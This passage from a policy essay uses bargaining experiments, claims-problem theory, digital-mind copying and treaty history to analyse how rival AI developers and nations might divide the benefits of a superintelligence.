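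When neither player was sure what the other knew, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms but more often failed to reach a deal. Roth found that the two effects cancelled out, so these players earned no more on average than $5 players who didn't know about the $20 prize. The $20 players earned less, so adding a second kind of equality cost one side money without benefiting the other.

### When both sides insist

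Roth proposed an explanation for these failures in 1985. As Crawford describes it, the two kinds of equality reduce each player's many possible claims to two. The $5 player claims either 80 tickets or 50, and the $20 player claims either 50 or 20. The table shows what they get in a demand game, with the $5 player's tickets first.

| | $20 player claims 50 | $20 player claims 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **$5 player claims 80** | 0, 0 | 80, 20 |
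| **$5 player claims 50** | 50, 50 | 50, 20 |

If both players know which rule they are following, either rule works. The game also has an equilibrium in which neither can predict the other's claim. Let *h* be the probability that the $20 player claims 50. The $5 player gets 50 for certain by claiming 50, and 80(1 − *h*) on average by claiming 80. These payoffs are equal when *h* = 0.375. At any other value, the $5 player would have a clear best choice and so be predictable.

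Let *k* be the probability that the $5 player claims 80. The $20 player gets 20 for certain by claiming 20, and 50(1 − *k*) on average by claiming 50. Setting these equal gives *k* = 0.6. Both players therefore insist on their favourite rule, and get nothing, in 0.6 × 0.375 = 22.5 percent of pairs.

The players don't need to choose at random for this to happen. Some may be stubborn and others accommodating, as long as nobody can tell which kind they are facing. On average, the $5 player ends up with 50 tickets and the $20 player with 20, which is what each would have got by accepting the other's rule. The other 30 tickets are wasted, 22.5 through disagreement and 7.5 because both players sometimes give way and leave tickets unclaimed.

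It is odd for people who can exchange messages to leave tickets unclaimed. Connell and Rasmusen's *Splitting a Pie* traces examples of such equilibria to Roth's 1985 work and discusses other rules for claims that total less than the whole, such as splitting the remainder equally. Under that rule, if both players give way, the $5 player gets 65 tickets and the $20 player gets 35. Giving way becomes more attractive, so the probabilities of insisting fall to 0.43 and 0.23, and disagreement falls to 9.9 percent.

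The same method gives a rate for any pair of rival divisions. In the four-nation example, suppose B, C and D act as one side against A, and the only candidates are equal shares per developer and equal shares per person. A claims 66.7 percent under the per-developer division or 10 percent under the per-person division, and the others claim 33.3 percent or 90 percent, respectively.

| Rival divisions | Disagreement if the unclaimed part is lost | Disagreement if they split it |
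|---|---|---|
| 50–50 and 80–20 | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| 50–50 and 75–25 | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| A against the rest: 66.7–33.3 and 10–90 | 54% | 34% |

Crawford says that Roth's equilibria gave disagreement rates close to those in the experiments. Both 22.5 and 9.9 percent lie between 8 and 33, but many models would fit a range that wide. In 1988, Roth and others ran a more comprehensive experiment and found that the model didn't fully explain how disagreement varied between situations. This is a reason to distrust the bottom row in particular, which extends the model to a much larger conflict than Roth's players faced. The model is more reliable for explaining how two reasonable claims can be incompatible even though both players understand the game.

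### Guessing without messages

Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden studied tacit bargaining in a 1992 experiment that Isoni and colleagues review. Each player received four cards from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10 and any other combination was worthless, so two players who each held some aces had to pool them to earn anything. Each then demanded part of the £10. A player could ask for £5, treating the two as equals, or for £2.50 per ace they held.

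| Aces held | Demanded £5 | Demanded £2.50 per ace | Demanded £6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48% | 33% | |
| Two | 95% | 95% (the same £5) | |
| Three | 52% | 12% | 24% |

When each player had two aces, both rules gave the same division and nearly everyone followed it. If we pair those players at random, both demand £5 about 90 percent of the time. If we pair one-ace players with three-ace players, both demand £5 only 25 percent of the time. At least 17 percent of these pairs get nothing, because the one-ace player demands £5 and the three-ace player demands £6 or £7.50. In another 17 percent, the one-ace player demands £2.50 and the three-ace player £5, which leaves a quarter of the money unclaimed.

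The players who demanded £6 were probably looking for a compromise, since £6 is a round number roughly halfway between £5 and £7.50. But a compromise is hard to reach without talking. A demand for £6 is too much if the other player demands £5, and it leaves £1.50 unclaimed if the other player demands £2.50.

Like the Netherlands in the chip supply chain, a player with one ace contributes less than its partner, but the partner can't do without it. Equal shares between the parties were more popular in this experiment than shares by contribution, even among players with three aces. This is weak evidence for equal shares per developer over shares by investment, because the players got their aces by luck, while developers would say they had earned what they contribute.

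Even a trivial conflict of interest can stop people from coordinating on a focal point. In 2008, Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich asked pairs to choose between options labelled X and Y, with a payment only if they matched. When both options paid each player $5, 76 percent chose X, enough for two random players to match 64 percent of the time. When one player instead got $5.10 for matching on X and the other got $5.10 for matching on Y, with the other payments still at $5, only 52 percent chose X. The matching rate fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from tossing coins. Raising the larger payment to $6 or $10 gave matching rates of 46 and 47 percent.

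These failures had different causes. With $6 or $10 available, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more. With $5.10, the players favoured by X chose it less often than the others did, as if each side were trying to give way. By the threshold calculation, a player with 10 cents at stake should give way once they are 50.5 percent sure of the other's choice, so the money was too small to outweigh the label. More likely, the difference in payments gave the players something else to think about, and they no longer expected each other to go by the label. Schelling's conjecture that focal points survive when the parties' own interests are minor looks too optimistic here.

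Other experiments found a more gradual decline. In a 2013 experiment, Isoni and three colleagues put two discs, each worth money, on a grid, and two players claimed discs without talking. If both claimed the same disc, both got nothing. In some games, each disc lay closer to a different player, which suggested that each player should take the nearer one. In others, the positions suggested no division. The table shows what share of the available money the players could expect to earn.

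| Value of the two discs | A disc near each player | Neutral positions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The discs' positions helped a great deal when the discs were equally valuable and hardly at all when one was worth ten times as much. Nation A would get more than six times as much from equal shares per developer as from equal shares per person, so its situation is closer to the tenfold case than to the equal one.

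Unequal payoffs hindered coordination less than conflict over who would benefit. Isoni and two colleagues tested this with a game about a couple choosing between two pizza restaurants, in which one partner enjoys pizza more and so gains more at either place. Even when one player earned 17 and the other 4, these pairs matched more often than pairs whose players preferred different options. People can apparently converge on a very unequal division if the person who gets less would not do better under another available division. When equal shares can be counted per person, per nation or per developer, almost everyone who loses under one version would do better under another.

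An equal option attracts people when there is only one. In 2014, Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing gave players three options: two that each favoured one player, and a third that paid both the same middling amount. When no label stood out, players chose the equal option most often. Crawford and his colleagues also tested games with three options, where the label helped most when it pointed to an option that paid both players the same.

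One-sided communication can also settle a conflict. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and others, two players had to pick the same option out of two. One option paid 600 points to the first player and 200 to the second, and the other did the reverse. Without messages, both chose the first player's favourite 19 percent of the time. When the first player could send a non-binding message beforehand, this rose to 96 percent. The heads of AI companies can all speak in public, so none has this advantage for long. But the result suggests that an early, clear statement in favour of one rule could matter a lot if the others stayed silent.

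### Compromise and self-serving fairness

When people can talk, they often treat two rival rules as the ends of a bargaining range. Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, had students play department heads who divided a salary budget. In previous years, management had given 75 percent to the better performer and 25 percent to the other. Now a general-knowledge quiz determined who had performed better, the budget was smaller, and the two had to agree on a split themselves. Precedent favoured 75–25, and 50–50 was the obvious alternative.

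When pairs had ten minutes to exchange messages and offers, only 1 in 29 failed to agree. Because the players could talk, they did not have to choose one rule or the other, and all but one of the agreements gave the high performer between 50 and about 60 percent. Under the two-claim model, 16.7 percent of pairs would fail to agree, or 6.7 percent if they split whatever nobody claimed.

The experimenters also asked each student in private what a neutral arbitrator would consider a fair share for the high performer. High performers said 65 percent on average, and low performers said 56 percent. Their opening offers were further apart, at 72 and 46 percent. In 1997, Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein had described this kind of self-serving bias as an explanation for failed bargaining. The bias was limited here, since hardly any low performer thought the high performer deserved less than half.

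The bias makes tacit bargaining harder than simple greed would. A greedy negotiator knows that the other side disagrees, but one who sincerely believes that any neutral judge would prefer their rule may expect the other side to see this too, and so hold out longer. Officials in India could easily come to believe that equal shares per person are obviously fair, while officials in Tuvalu could come to believe the same about one share per nation.

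Bolton and Karagözoğlu then gave high performers more bargaining power. When high performers could end the talks at any time with a take-it-or-leave-it offer, their average share rose from 55 to 60 percent. When a single such offer replaced the talks altogether, their share rose to 64 percent, and 7 percent of pairs failed to agree. The students' views of what was fair hardly changed. Most settlements still fell between the two rules, so the rules limited how much high performers could gain from their added power.

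Other experiments on precedent also suggest that people settle closer to equality than their stated principles imply. Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, found that old claims influence bargaining even when there is no longer enough money to meet them. In related work, they asked people which division was fairest, and most favoured shares proportional to the old claims. But actual agreements came closest to the "constrained equal-award" rule, which gives everyone the same amount unless that would exceed their claim.

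Bolton and Karagözoğlu's results fit this rule well. The old salaries were 3,360 and 1,120 points, and the new budget was usually 2,420. An equal split would give each person 1,210, which is more than the low performer's old salary, so the rule gives the low performer 1,120 and the high performer 1,300, or 54 percent. When neither side had special power, the high performer received 55 percent on average. A developer's investors might therefore argue for shares based on investment but accept a much more equal split if they could negotiate.

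A third option can also help people agree. The economist John Bone and his colleagues offered pairs of players two options, each favouring a different player, and a third that looked like a reasonable compromise. The pairs agreed on the compromise fairly often, although Nash's theory rules it out.

Talking doesn't remove the danger of a standoff. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (2014), Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues let players claim and release discs in full view of each other before a deadline. The players tended to reach agreements that wasted nothing and were as equal as possible. When the shares couldn't be equal, the position of the discs mainly affected who got the larger one. But a summary by the American Economic Association notes that many pairs played chicken, with both players claiming the most valuable disc and waiting for the other to withdraw.

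In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (2019), players could look to a precedent of two thirds to one third or to an equal split. Under more time pressure, they disagreed more often and were less likely to agree on equal shares. Rivals who thought superintelligence was only months away would be under the same kind of pressure.

Expectations can also sustain a division that no principle recommends. Roth and Schoumaker imagine someone who has bargained many times and always received 80 percent, because the opponents were secretly working for the experimenter. A new opponent who knows this record would take a big risk by asking for more than 20 percent. Their experiment confirmed that bargainers with different expectations obtain different payoffs in the same game. One early agreement over AI could therefore influence later ones, whatever the reasons for its terms.

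### From students to states and developers

Roth's players had advantages that rival developers lack. Each game had only two players, they could negotiate, and the experimenters enforced their agreements. Even so, up to a third of pairs failed to agree in the worst condition. This suggests that competing rules would be at least as difficult for rivals who can't negotiate or rely on enforcement, especially if there are more than two.

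The rivals do have far more at stake, which might make them think harder. Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen tested this in 2015 by running games like Crawford's with payments a tenth as large and three times as large. Higher payments made people more likely to follow the label when their interests aligned, but not when they conflicted. Even tripled, payments like Crawford's come to no more than about $30, so the experiment can't show how officials would behave if they feared for their country's survival.

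Governments and companies also decide in groups, which may help them agree. In a 2019 experiment by Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng, groups of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when little money depended on who gave way. Cultural differences may make agreement harder, because two governments could react differently to the same cue. Jackson and Xing found that Indian players were more likely than Americans to follow a label that pointed to an unequal division, while Americans responded more to a label on the equal one.

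The rivals also would not know exactly what each division was worth to the others. In another experiment with discs, players who knew only their own values claimed the near disc less often than players who knew everyone's. Hiding the conflict of interest therefore did not restore the focal point, even though people can't resent an advantage they don't know about.

The habit of compromise, at least, exists outside the laboratory. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues found in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining Theory and Widespread Evidence from the Field* that people bargaining in settings from used-car sales to trade tariffs favour splitting the difference between the last two offers. Rivals can use this rule only after they have made offers.

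The experiments differ most from the race in what happens when the two sides fail to agree. In most of these games, both players then get nothing. A developer can still race, and the leader might expect more from racing than from any equal rule. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, ran a closer comparison, in which players earned the amounts they would receive if they failed to agree. About a quarter of the time, one player's amount was more than half of what they were dividing, so that player would lose money by accepting an equal split. Players still made less use of a strong position than theory predicts. Nation A, which could expect 56.7 percent of the prize from racing, would be in that position. But its leaders would be giving up far more than a student's few dollars, and they would have to justify it to their generals and voters.

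## Changing the count by splitting, merging and copying

Even if rivals agree on the same rule for equal shares, a party can raise its share by counting as more units. When *n* parties get equal shares and one splits in two, its combined share rises from 1/*n* to 2/(*n* + 1). With three parties, its share rises from a third to a half, and with 193 it nearly doubles. Rivals who expect one another to do this can't predict what they will get, so the unit has to be hard to multiply.

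### Splits and mergers

In the four-nation example, A hosts two developers, B hosts one, and D has 40 of the 100 people. The table shows how a few changes in the count affect the shares, in percent.

| Change | Rule | Whose share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's developer splits in two | Per developer | B | 33.3 | 50 |
| A's two developers merge | Per developer | A | 66.7 | 50 |
| D becomes two nations | Per nation | D's people | 25 | 40 |
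| A and B become one nation | Per nation | Their people | 50 | 33.3 |
| D becomes two nations | Per person | D's people | 40 | 40 |

A would probably respond to B's split by splitting its own developers. If each of them splits, A is back at 66.7 percent, and B has a reason to split again. Companies can do this cheaply, since lawyers can register a second developer while the same engineers keep using the same data centre. Splitting a nation is much harder, and D's government might oppose it because it now controls 25 percent, while each of the two new governments would control only 20 percent.

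When two of *n* parties merge, their combined share goes from 2/*n* to 1/(*n* − 1), which is a loss if *n* is greater than 2. Equal shares per developer therefore discourage mergers, even though mergers would leave fewer rivals in the race.

The number of companies can also change while the number of AI labs stays the same. In February 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). Five months later, the lab changed its name to SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). On a list of AI developers, only the name would have changed. But if the parties had counted every company that supplies something essential, SpaceX might have had its own share before the deal, because Musk wants to build data centres in space (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires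 his xAI*). The merger would then have left Musk with one share instead of two. If xAI had merged with Anthropic instead, the list of labs would have become shorter too.

### Proportional shares and their limits

Economists study splitting and merging in claims problems, where an estate is too small to pay everyone who has a claim on it. The usual example is a bankrupt company and its creditors. A creditor could divide one claim among several fictitious people, or a married couple could present their two claims as one.

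Barry O'Neill proved in 1982 that, under four assumptions, if splitting or merging claims never changes what a group gets in total, the rule must divide the estate in proportion to claims. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) lists the assumptions: people with equal claims get equal amounts, a tiny change in a claim never causes a jump in the awards, the rule pays out the whole estate, and adding someone with a claim of zero changes nothing.

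The four nations show why. If each nation's claim is its population and every nation is split into blocks of ten people, A has one block, B three, C two and D four. The ten blocks have equal claims, so each gets a tenth. If splitting never changes a total, D must also have had 40 percent before the split. Likewise, A must have had 10 percent, B 30 and C 20, which are the equal shares per person. Under equal national shares, nations that could split freely would also move the result toward equal shares per person, because populous nations can split into more nations.

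Other rules reward either splitting or merging, and *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) includes small examples of both. Suppose two people each claim 1, a third claims 2, and the estate is 2. The equal awards rule, which fitted the salary experiment, gives everyone the same amount, capped at their claim. The equal losses rule leaves everyone short of their claim by the same amount, except that nobody receives less than zero.

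| Rule | The two small claimants get separately | They get as one claimant of 2 | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.33 | 1 | Splitting |
| Proportional | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Equal losses | 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.67 | 1 | Merging |

O'Neill's result supports shares by investment or computing power over equal shares per developer. If a developer splits in two, the number of developers rises by one, but their total computing power stays the same. Equal shares per person are similarly protected against the redrawing of borders, since dividing a nation doesn't change the number of people.

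The protection doesn't cover lying. All the standard rules give more to people who claim more. Zumer and colleagues calculate that, to keep claimants honest under the proportional rule, proving a true claim must cost nothing and each false dollar claimed must cost the claimant at least a dollar in legal fees and penalties. Rival developers have no court to impose these conditions. A developer could exaggerate its computing power, and an honest one might have to reveal secrets to prove its own.

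Zumer and colleagues also describe a 2012 result by Itai Ashlagi and others about people who can claim any amount up to a common limit. Under any rule that pays out the whole estate, treats equal claimants equally and never gives a smaller award for a larger claim, everyone ends up with either an equal share of the estate or the limit, whichever is smaller. So if nobody can check the claims, a proportional rule is likely to lead back to equal shares per claimant, and claimants can again gain by splitting.

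### Bargaining as one party or as many

The economist John Harsanyi found a similar effect in negotiations, which economists call the joint-bargaining paradox. Suppose three people can share $100 if all of them agree. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives each $33.33. If two of them bargain as a single party, each party gets $50, so the two partners get $25 each. They lose by uniting because they have one veto between them instead of two.

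Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, replaced each of two bargainers with a group of identical ones. Suppose the first side has *p* members and gets a share *x*, the second has *q* members and gets the rest, and every member benefits from the whole of their side's share. The Nash solution then maximises *x*ᵖ(1 − *x*)^*q*, which gives *x* = *p* / (*p* + *q*), so each side's share is proportional to its size. If one side has two members and the other has one, the larger side gets two thirds.

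If four nations bargain as single parties, the Nash solution gives each nation 25 percent. The nations get 10, 30, 20 and 40 percent if all 100 people bargain individually and each can block a deal. Equal shares per nation and per person are the same solution applied to different lists of parties, and bargaining theory doesn't determine which list is right.

But no actual negotiation would give every Indian a veto. Most citizens can't block anything on their own, but their government can. They would lose by uniting only if each had a seat in the negotiation to give up. The paradox also assumes that nothing happens without everyone's agreement. Chae and Heidhues show that forming a coalition can benefit its members when that assumption is false. It is false in a race, because a leading developer can go ahead without the rest.

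A coalition's internal rules also affect how well it bargains. In the model in *The Harsanyi paradox and the 'right to talk' in bargaining among coalitions*, members who join a coalition keep their own chances to make proposals, and the paradox disappears in the example studied. Yoo and Sethi's *Group Bargaining* examines how the bargaining rules within each of two countries affect their power over each other when a treaty would create winners and losers at home. A government that must satisfy its legislature, its army and two developers might get more than one that can sign alone, since its rivals know it has less room to give way. It would then want to look like several parties while the shares are set. Afterwards it would rather act as one, since when votes are allocated per developer, A controls a majority only if it directs both of its developers.

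Splitting gains a party much less if shares start from what each party could expect from a race. In the earlier example of three developers, avoiding a 15 percent risk of catastrophe left an extra 15 percent of the prize to divide, and the Nash solution gives each developer what it could expect from a race plus a third of that extra. Suppose the second developer splits in two and the halves together keep its 30 percent chance of winning. With four parties, the two halves together get 7.5 percentage points of the extra, up from 5. Under plain equal shares, the same split would gain them 16.7 points instead of 2.5. However, starting from the expected results of a race requires everyone to agree on the chances of winning.

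### Copied people

People are harder to multiply than companies or nations. A person can't split in two, and moving to another country doesn't change how many people there are. Births increase the number, but slowly. If India's population grew one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, its share would rise from 17.8 to only about 20.9 percent in 20 years. Existing citizens wouldn't gain from this, because each newborn would receive a separate share. A government that controlled its citizens' shares would eventually gain.

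Digital minds could remove this protection. These are conscious or at least person-like minds running on computers, including "uploads" of particular human brains. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that software can be copied exactly and quickly if the hardware is available, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. Starting from one mind, 33 doublings produce 8.6 billion minds, more than the number of people alive. If each had a full share, whoever controlled them would have over half the total. Because the number of copies depends on hardware, equal shares per person would become shares in proportion to computing power, and the largest developers have the most computing power.

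A universal basic income has the same problem. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds had as strong a claim to it as humans do, governments could quickly run out of money. An equal payment would have to fall towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which is less than a human needs.

Counting only biological humans would prevent copying from changing the count, but Shulman and Bostrom propose a principle of non-discrimination that makes this rule hard to justify. Under this principle, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Shulman and Bostrom suggest regulating copying in ways that people would accept for themselves. They expect that if humans could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would change to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones".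 For example, someone who made copies might have to share a single vote with them.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. They allow that the law might limit the political power of illegal copies, despite their equal moral status, to remove the incentive to make them.

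Sharing one vote among copies is the same remedy as O'Neill's, because the original has a fixed claim that copying only divides. This works for uploads, which each have an original, but not for digital minds designed from scratch. Giving new minds nothing excludes beings that may deserve as much as anyone, while giving each a full share lets a developer gain shares by designing new minds instead of copying old ones. *Ideas wanted*, a forum post on democracy among uploads, asked readers for ways to preserve one person, one vote in such a world. Rivals can hardly expect one another to converge on an answer when specialists were still asking for suggestions.

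### A date for the count

The parties could avoid much of this by fixing the list of recipients on a particular date. A developer that later split would still have one share to divide between its parts, and a company that bought another would inherit the other's share, as SpaceX would have inherited xAI's. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2003) study rules under which no group can increase its total by moving claims or other characteristics among its members. Equal division among the parties on a fixed list meets that condition, since transferring staff or computers between them doesn't change how many are listed.

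A future cutoff date would start a rush to split beforehand, so the date should be in the past or come as a surprise. But no past date stands out, and rivals choosing among the day the race began, the last New Year's Day and the day somebody first proposed the rule might each expect the others to choose differently. The day the superintelligence starts running is a more obvious choice, but the winner would control its timing and could make copies the day before. Arbital refers to people who are "still alive" without specifying a date.

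If shares go to people, the date on which they are counted hardly matters to the rivals. The world's population grows by less than 1 percent a year, so two governments that assume dates a year apart still expect almost the same shares. The date matters a great deal to a child born just after it, who would get nothing, but that child's exclusion gives no developer a reason to race. All this assumes that the date comes before anyone can copy minds, because after that, moving it by a month could double the count.

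The list of nations has been even steadier. The UN has had 193 members since South Sudan joined in 2011, so any cutoff date since then gives the same list. A government can't add members by declaring new states, because each needs the approval of the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. But UN membership has never come with a share of control over a superintelligence. If India could get its 28 states admitted separately, they would have 28 of 220 shares, or 12.7 percent of the total instead of 0.52 percent. Other large countries would want the same, and the five with a veto could trade admissions among themselves. Closing the list would stop this, though India would have little reason to accept a date chosen to keep it at one share.

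A closed list works worst when shares go to developers. A company that fell behind after the date, or gave up AI altogether, would keep its full share, while a newcomer that caught up would have no share and therefore a strong reason to race. Reopening the list to include the newcomer would bring back the incentive to split. The rule therefore can't reliably both prevent splitting and include everyone able to start a race.

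Counting living people therefore gives the most stable expectation, as long as the parties exclude copies or make them share their original's weight. Nations come second because, although the UN list is clearer today, an equal share of a superintelligence for each member would give large countries a strong reason to change that list.

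## How treaties and institutions chose between persons, states and contributors

Governments dividing votes, money and natural resources among themselves have often had to choose whether to count persons, states or contributions. These cases show how they chose between kinds of equality when they had time to argue, though none involved a superintelligence.

### Persons and states in one legislature

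In 1787, delegates from twelve American states met in Philadelphia to revise the Articles of Confederation, under which each state had one vote in Congress. On 29 May, Edmund Randolph presented the Virginia Plan, which favoured the large states. It would have allotted votes in both houses of a new legislature according to "Quotas of contribution, or to the number of free inhabitants", leaving open whether votes would follow money or persons. On 15 June, William Paterson presented the rival New Jersey Plan, which kept one vote per state.

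The small states had leverage because they could leave. Delaware had forbidden its delegates to give up its equal vote, and one of them, Gunning Bedford, warned that small states might find "some foreign ally of more honor and good faith". After a tied vote on 2 July, the convention set up a committee with one member from each state. On 16 July, it approved a House of Representatives based on population and gave each state an equal vote in the Senate, by five states to four with Massachusetts divided.

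The small states also benefited from the convention's own voting rule, which gave each delegation one vote. At the start, some Pennsylvanians had wanted to refuse the small states an equal vote, but the Virginians talked them out of it. The four states that voted against the compromise on 16 July had about 1.5 million people in the 1790 census, and the five that voted for it had about 1.2 million. If the delegations' votes had been weighted by population, the compromise would have failed.

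The framers also had to bargain over whom to count. The Constitution counted three fifths of the enslaved population, which gave slaveholding states extra seats in the House although enslaved people couldn't vote. It apportioned direct taxes by the same count, so a state that wanted more seats had to accept a larger share of any such tax.

The Senate has since become much more unequal per person. Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware in 1790, while California had 69 times as many as Wyoming in 2020. Changing this is nearly impossible, because under Article V no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

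The Council of the European Union, where ministers from 27 governments vote on laws, counts both states and people in a single vote. Under Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union, most laws need the support of 55 percent of the governments, representing at least 65 percent of the population. A blocking minority must include at least four governments, so Germany, France and Italy can't block a law alone, although they have 47 percent of the Union's people.

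This rule took far longer to settle than the American one. The earlier Treaty of Nice gave Germany 29 votes and Spain and Poland 27 each, although they each had only about half of Germany's population. When a convention proposed a double majority in 2003, Spain and Poland blocked it. Governments agreed on higher thresholds in 2004, but French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution that contained them.

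In 2007, Poland proposed voting weights based on the square root of population, which would have reduced Germany's advantage over Poland from about 2.2:1 to about 1.5:1. The Polish prime minister, Jarosław Kaczyński, also argued that Poland would have had 66 million people but for the Second World War. The other governments accepted neither argument, but they agreed to delay the rule Poland opposed until November 2014. Even with reliable census figures, a government that disliked the result could dispute whom to count.

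### Equal votes and unequal money

Article 18 of the UN Charter gives each member one vote in the General Assembly, in keeping with the doctrine of sovereign equality. The great powers could accept this because most Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and because five of those powers have a veto in the Security Council, whose decisions can bind members.

The Soviet Union still tried to multiply its votes by asking in 1944 for separate UN membership for all sixteen of its republics. At Yalta in February 1945, it settled for two extra seats, for Ukraine and Belarus. The United States and Britain could bargain the number down because they could talk to Stalin. If the parties had only been guessing at one another's intentions, they would have had no reason to expect three Soviet seats rather than one or sixteen.

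Many of the same governments chose a different rule for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. At Bretton Woods in July 1944, they gave each member 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota, the amount it subscribes to the fund. Today, members share 5.5 percent of the votes equally, or about 0.03 percent each, and divide the rest in proportion to their quotas. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions, which need 85 percent.

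The quotas were supposed to come from a formula based on national income, trade and reserves. Raymond Mikesell, the US Treasury economist who devised it, later recalled that his superior, Harry Dexter White, had told him what results it should produce. The United States was to have about $2.9 billion and Britain about half as much, with the Soviet Union close behind Britain and China fourth.

The share of IMF votes split equally among members also shrank, from about 11 percent at the start to about 2 percent before a reform in 2011. It fell because each member's 250 basic votes stayed the same while quotas, which determine the other votes, kept rising. The reform set this share as a fixed percentage of all votes.

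### Orbits and the seabed

Countries disputed satellite orbits, a resource that nobody had made. Satellites about 36,000 kilometres above the equator stay over the same point on Earth, but they interfere with each other if they are too close together and use the same frequencies. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio, had let countries register positions first come, first served. Developing countries feared that the best positions would be gone before they could afford a satellite. In 1976, a group of equatorial countries claimed the parts of the orbit above their territory.

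Governments decided in 1979 to hold special conferences on sharing satellite orbits and frequencies, and finished a plan in 1988. The plan reserves at least one orbital position for every member country, with 800 megahertz of bandwidth, to serve its own territory. This is close to an equal share per nation, but it covers only certain frequency bands, which few satellites were using at the time. The first-come system still applies to most of the commercially valuable bands. Countries that already had satellites kept their advantage, and many of the others have never used their reserved positions.

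Deep-seabed minerals raise a harder problem, because any government could spend the income from mining them. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, opened for signature in 1982, calls these minerals the common heritage of humankind. It requires the International Seabed Authority to share the financial benefits equitably, but doesn't set the shares.

The International Seabed Authority's *Development of rules, regulations and procedures on the equitable sharing* (2021) contains the most detailed proposals. Its finance committee reasoned that every individual has an equal claim to a common heritage, so a country's share should start from its population. It would then raise the shares of poorer countries, because the convention gives special consideration to their needs. The money would go only to governments that had joined the convention. Members had paid for the Authority for years, so the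 committee thought it would be unfair for non-members to benefit equally.

The committee compared several formulas. In the original one, a country's share is proportional to

*P* × (*G* / *g*),

where *P* is its percentage of the members' population, *g* is its income per person and *G* is the average income per person. Another formula takes the square root of this quantity. Both then scale the results so that they add up to 100 percent. The last column of the table adds an equal split among the 167 countries in the calculation, for comparison.

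| | Percentage of population | Original formula | Square-root formula | Equal per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.51 | 27.72 | 7.23 | 0.60 |
| China | 21.23 | 5.90 | 3.34 | 0.60 |
| Pakistan | 3.19 | 5.38 | 3.18 | 0.60 |
| Tuvalu | under 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.0125 | 0.60 |

As in Poland's proposal, the square root favours small countries. If two countries are equally rich and one has a hundred times as many people, the larger one gets only ten times as much. A citizen of Tuvalu would get roughly 200 times as much as a citizen of India, compared with more than 100,000 times as much under equal national shares. Under the original formula, the Tuvaluan would get about a third as much as the Indian, because Tuvalu has a higher income per person.

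Even if there were $500 million to share, the square-root formula would give Tuvalu only $62,500. India would get $36 million, or less than three cents per person. The committee worried that direct payments would dissipate the benefits, and suggested a fund for research and training as an alternative or addition. Every country can benefit from knowledge about the seabed without dividing it into shares, but governments would still have to decide who controls the fund.

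According to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026), the committee was still discussing in July 2026 whether the fund now called the Common Heritage Fund should distribute benefits directly or indirectly. Jamaica, Costa Rica, Brazil and Argentina wanted to keep other methods open, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 23 July 2026* (2026). The Authority's council then asked the committee to continue its work. Pradeep Singh, a marine policy specialist, told Mongabay that the council would not adopt the wider mining rules in 2026 (*UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract*, 2026).

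The dispute over shares only partly explains the delay. Nobody has mined the deep seabed commercially, so there is no income to divide. *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle, 2026) reports that 46 countries support a moratorium or precautionary pause because of scientific uncertainty and environmental risks. Some delegates also expect mining to bring in too little for benefit-sharing to work well. Even so, governments still have no formula for sharing the proceeds, although a UN report was comparing options in 1971.

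Contributors have more influence over the Authority's decisions than over its proposed payments. Each member has one vote in the Assembly, but the 36-seat Council reserves places for major consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining and major exporters, as well as for developing countries and geographic regions. Members fund the Authority according to the UN's scale of contributions, each paying between 0.01 and 22 percent of the total.

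Meanwhile, a country outside the convention may start mining without the others. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, expects a US decision on its application by mid-December 2026. Many members of the Authority say that mining under such a permit would break international law. A leading AI developer would be in a similar position if the others agreed on how to divide superintelligence and it could build one without them.

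### Equal emissions per person

If the world limits its greenhouse gas emissions, somebody has to decide how much each country may emit. In *One World* (2002), the philosopher Peter Singer compared several principles, including making polluters pay for past damage, giving everyone an equal share from now on and favouring the worst off.

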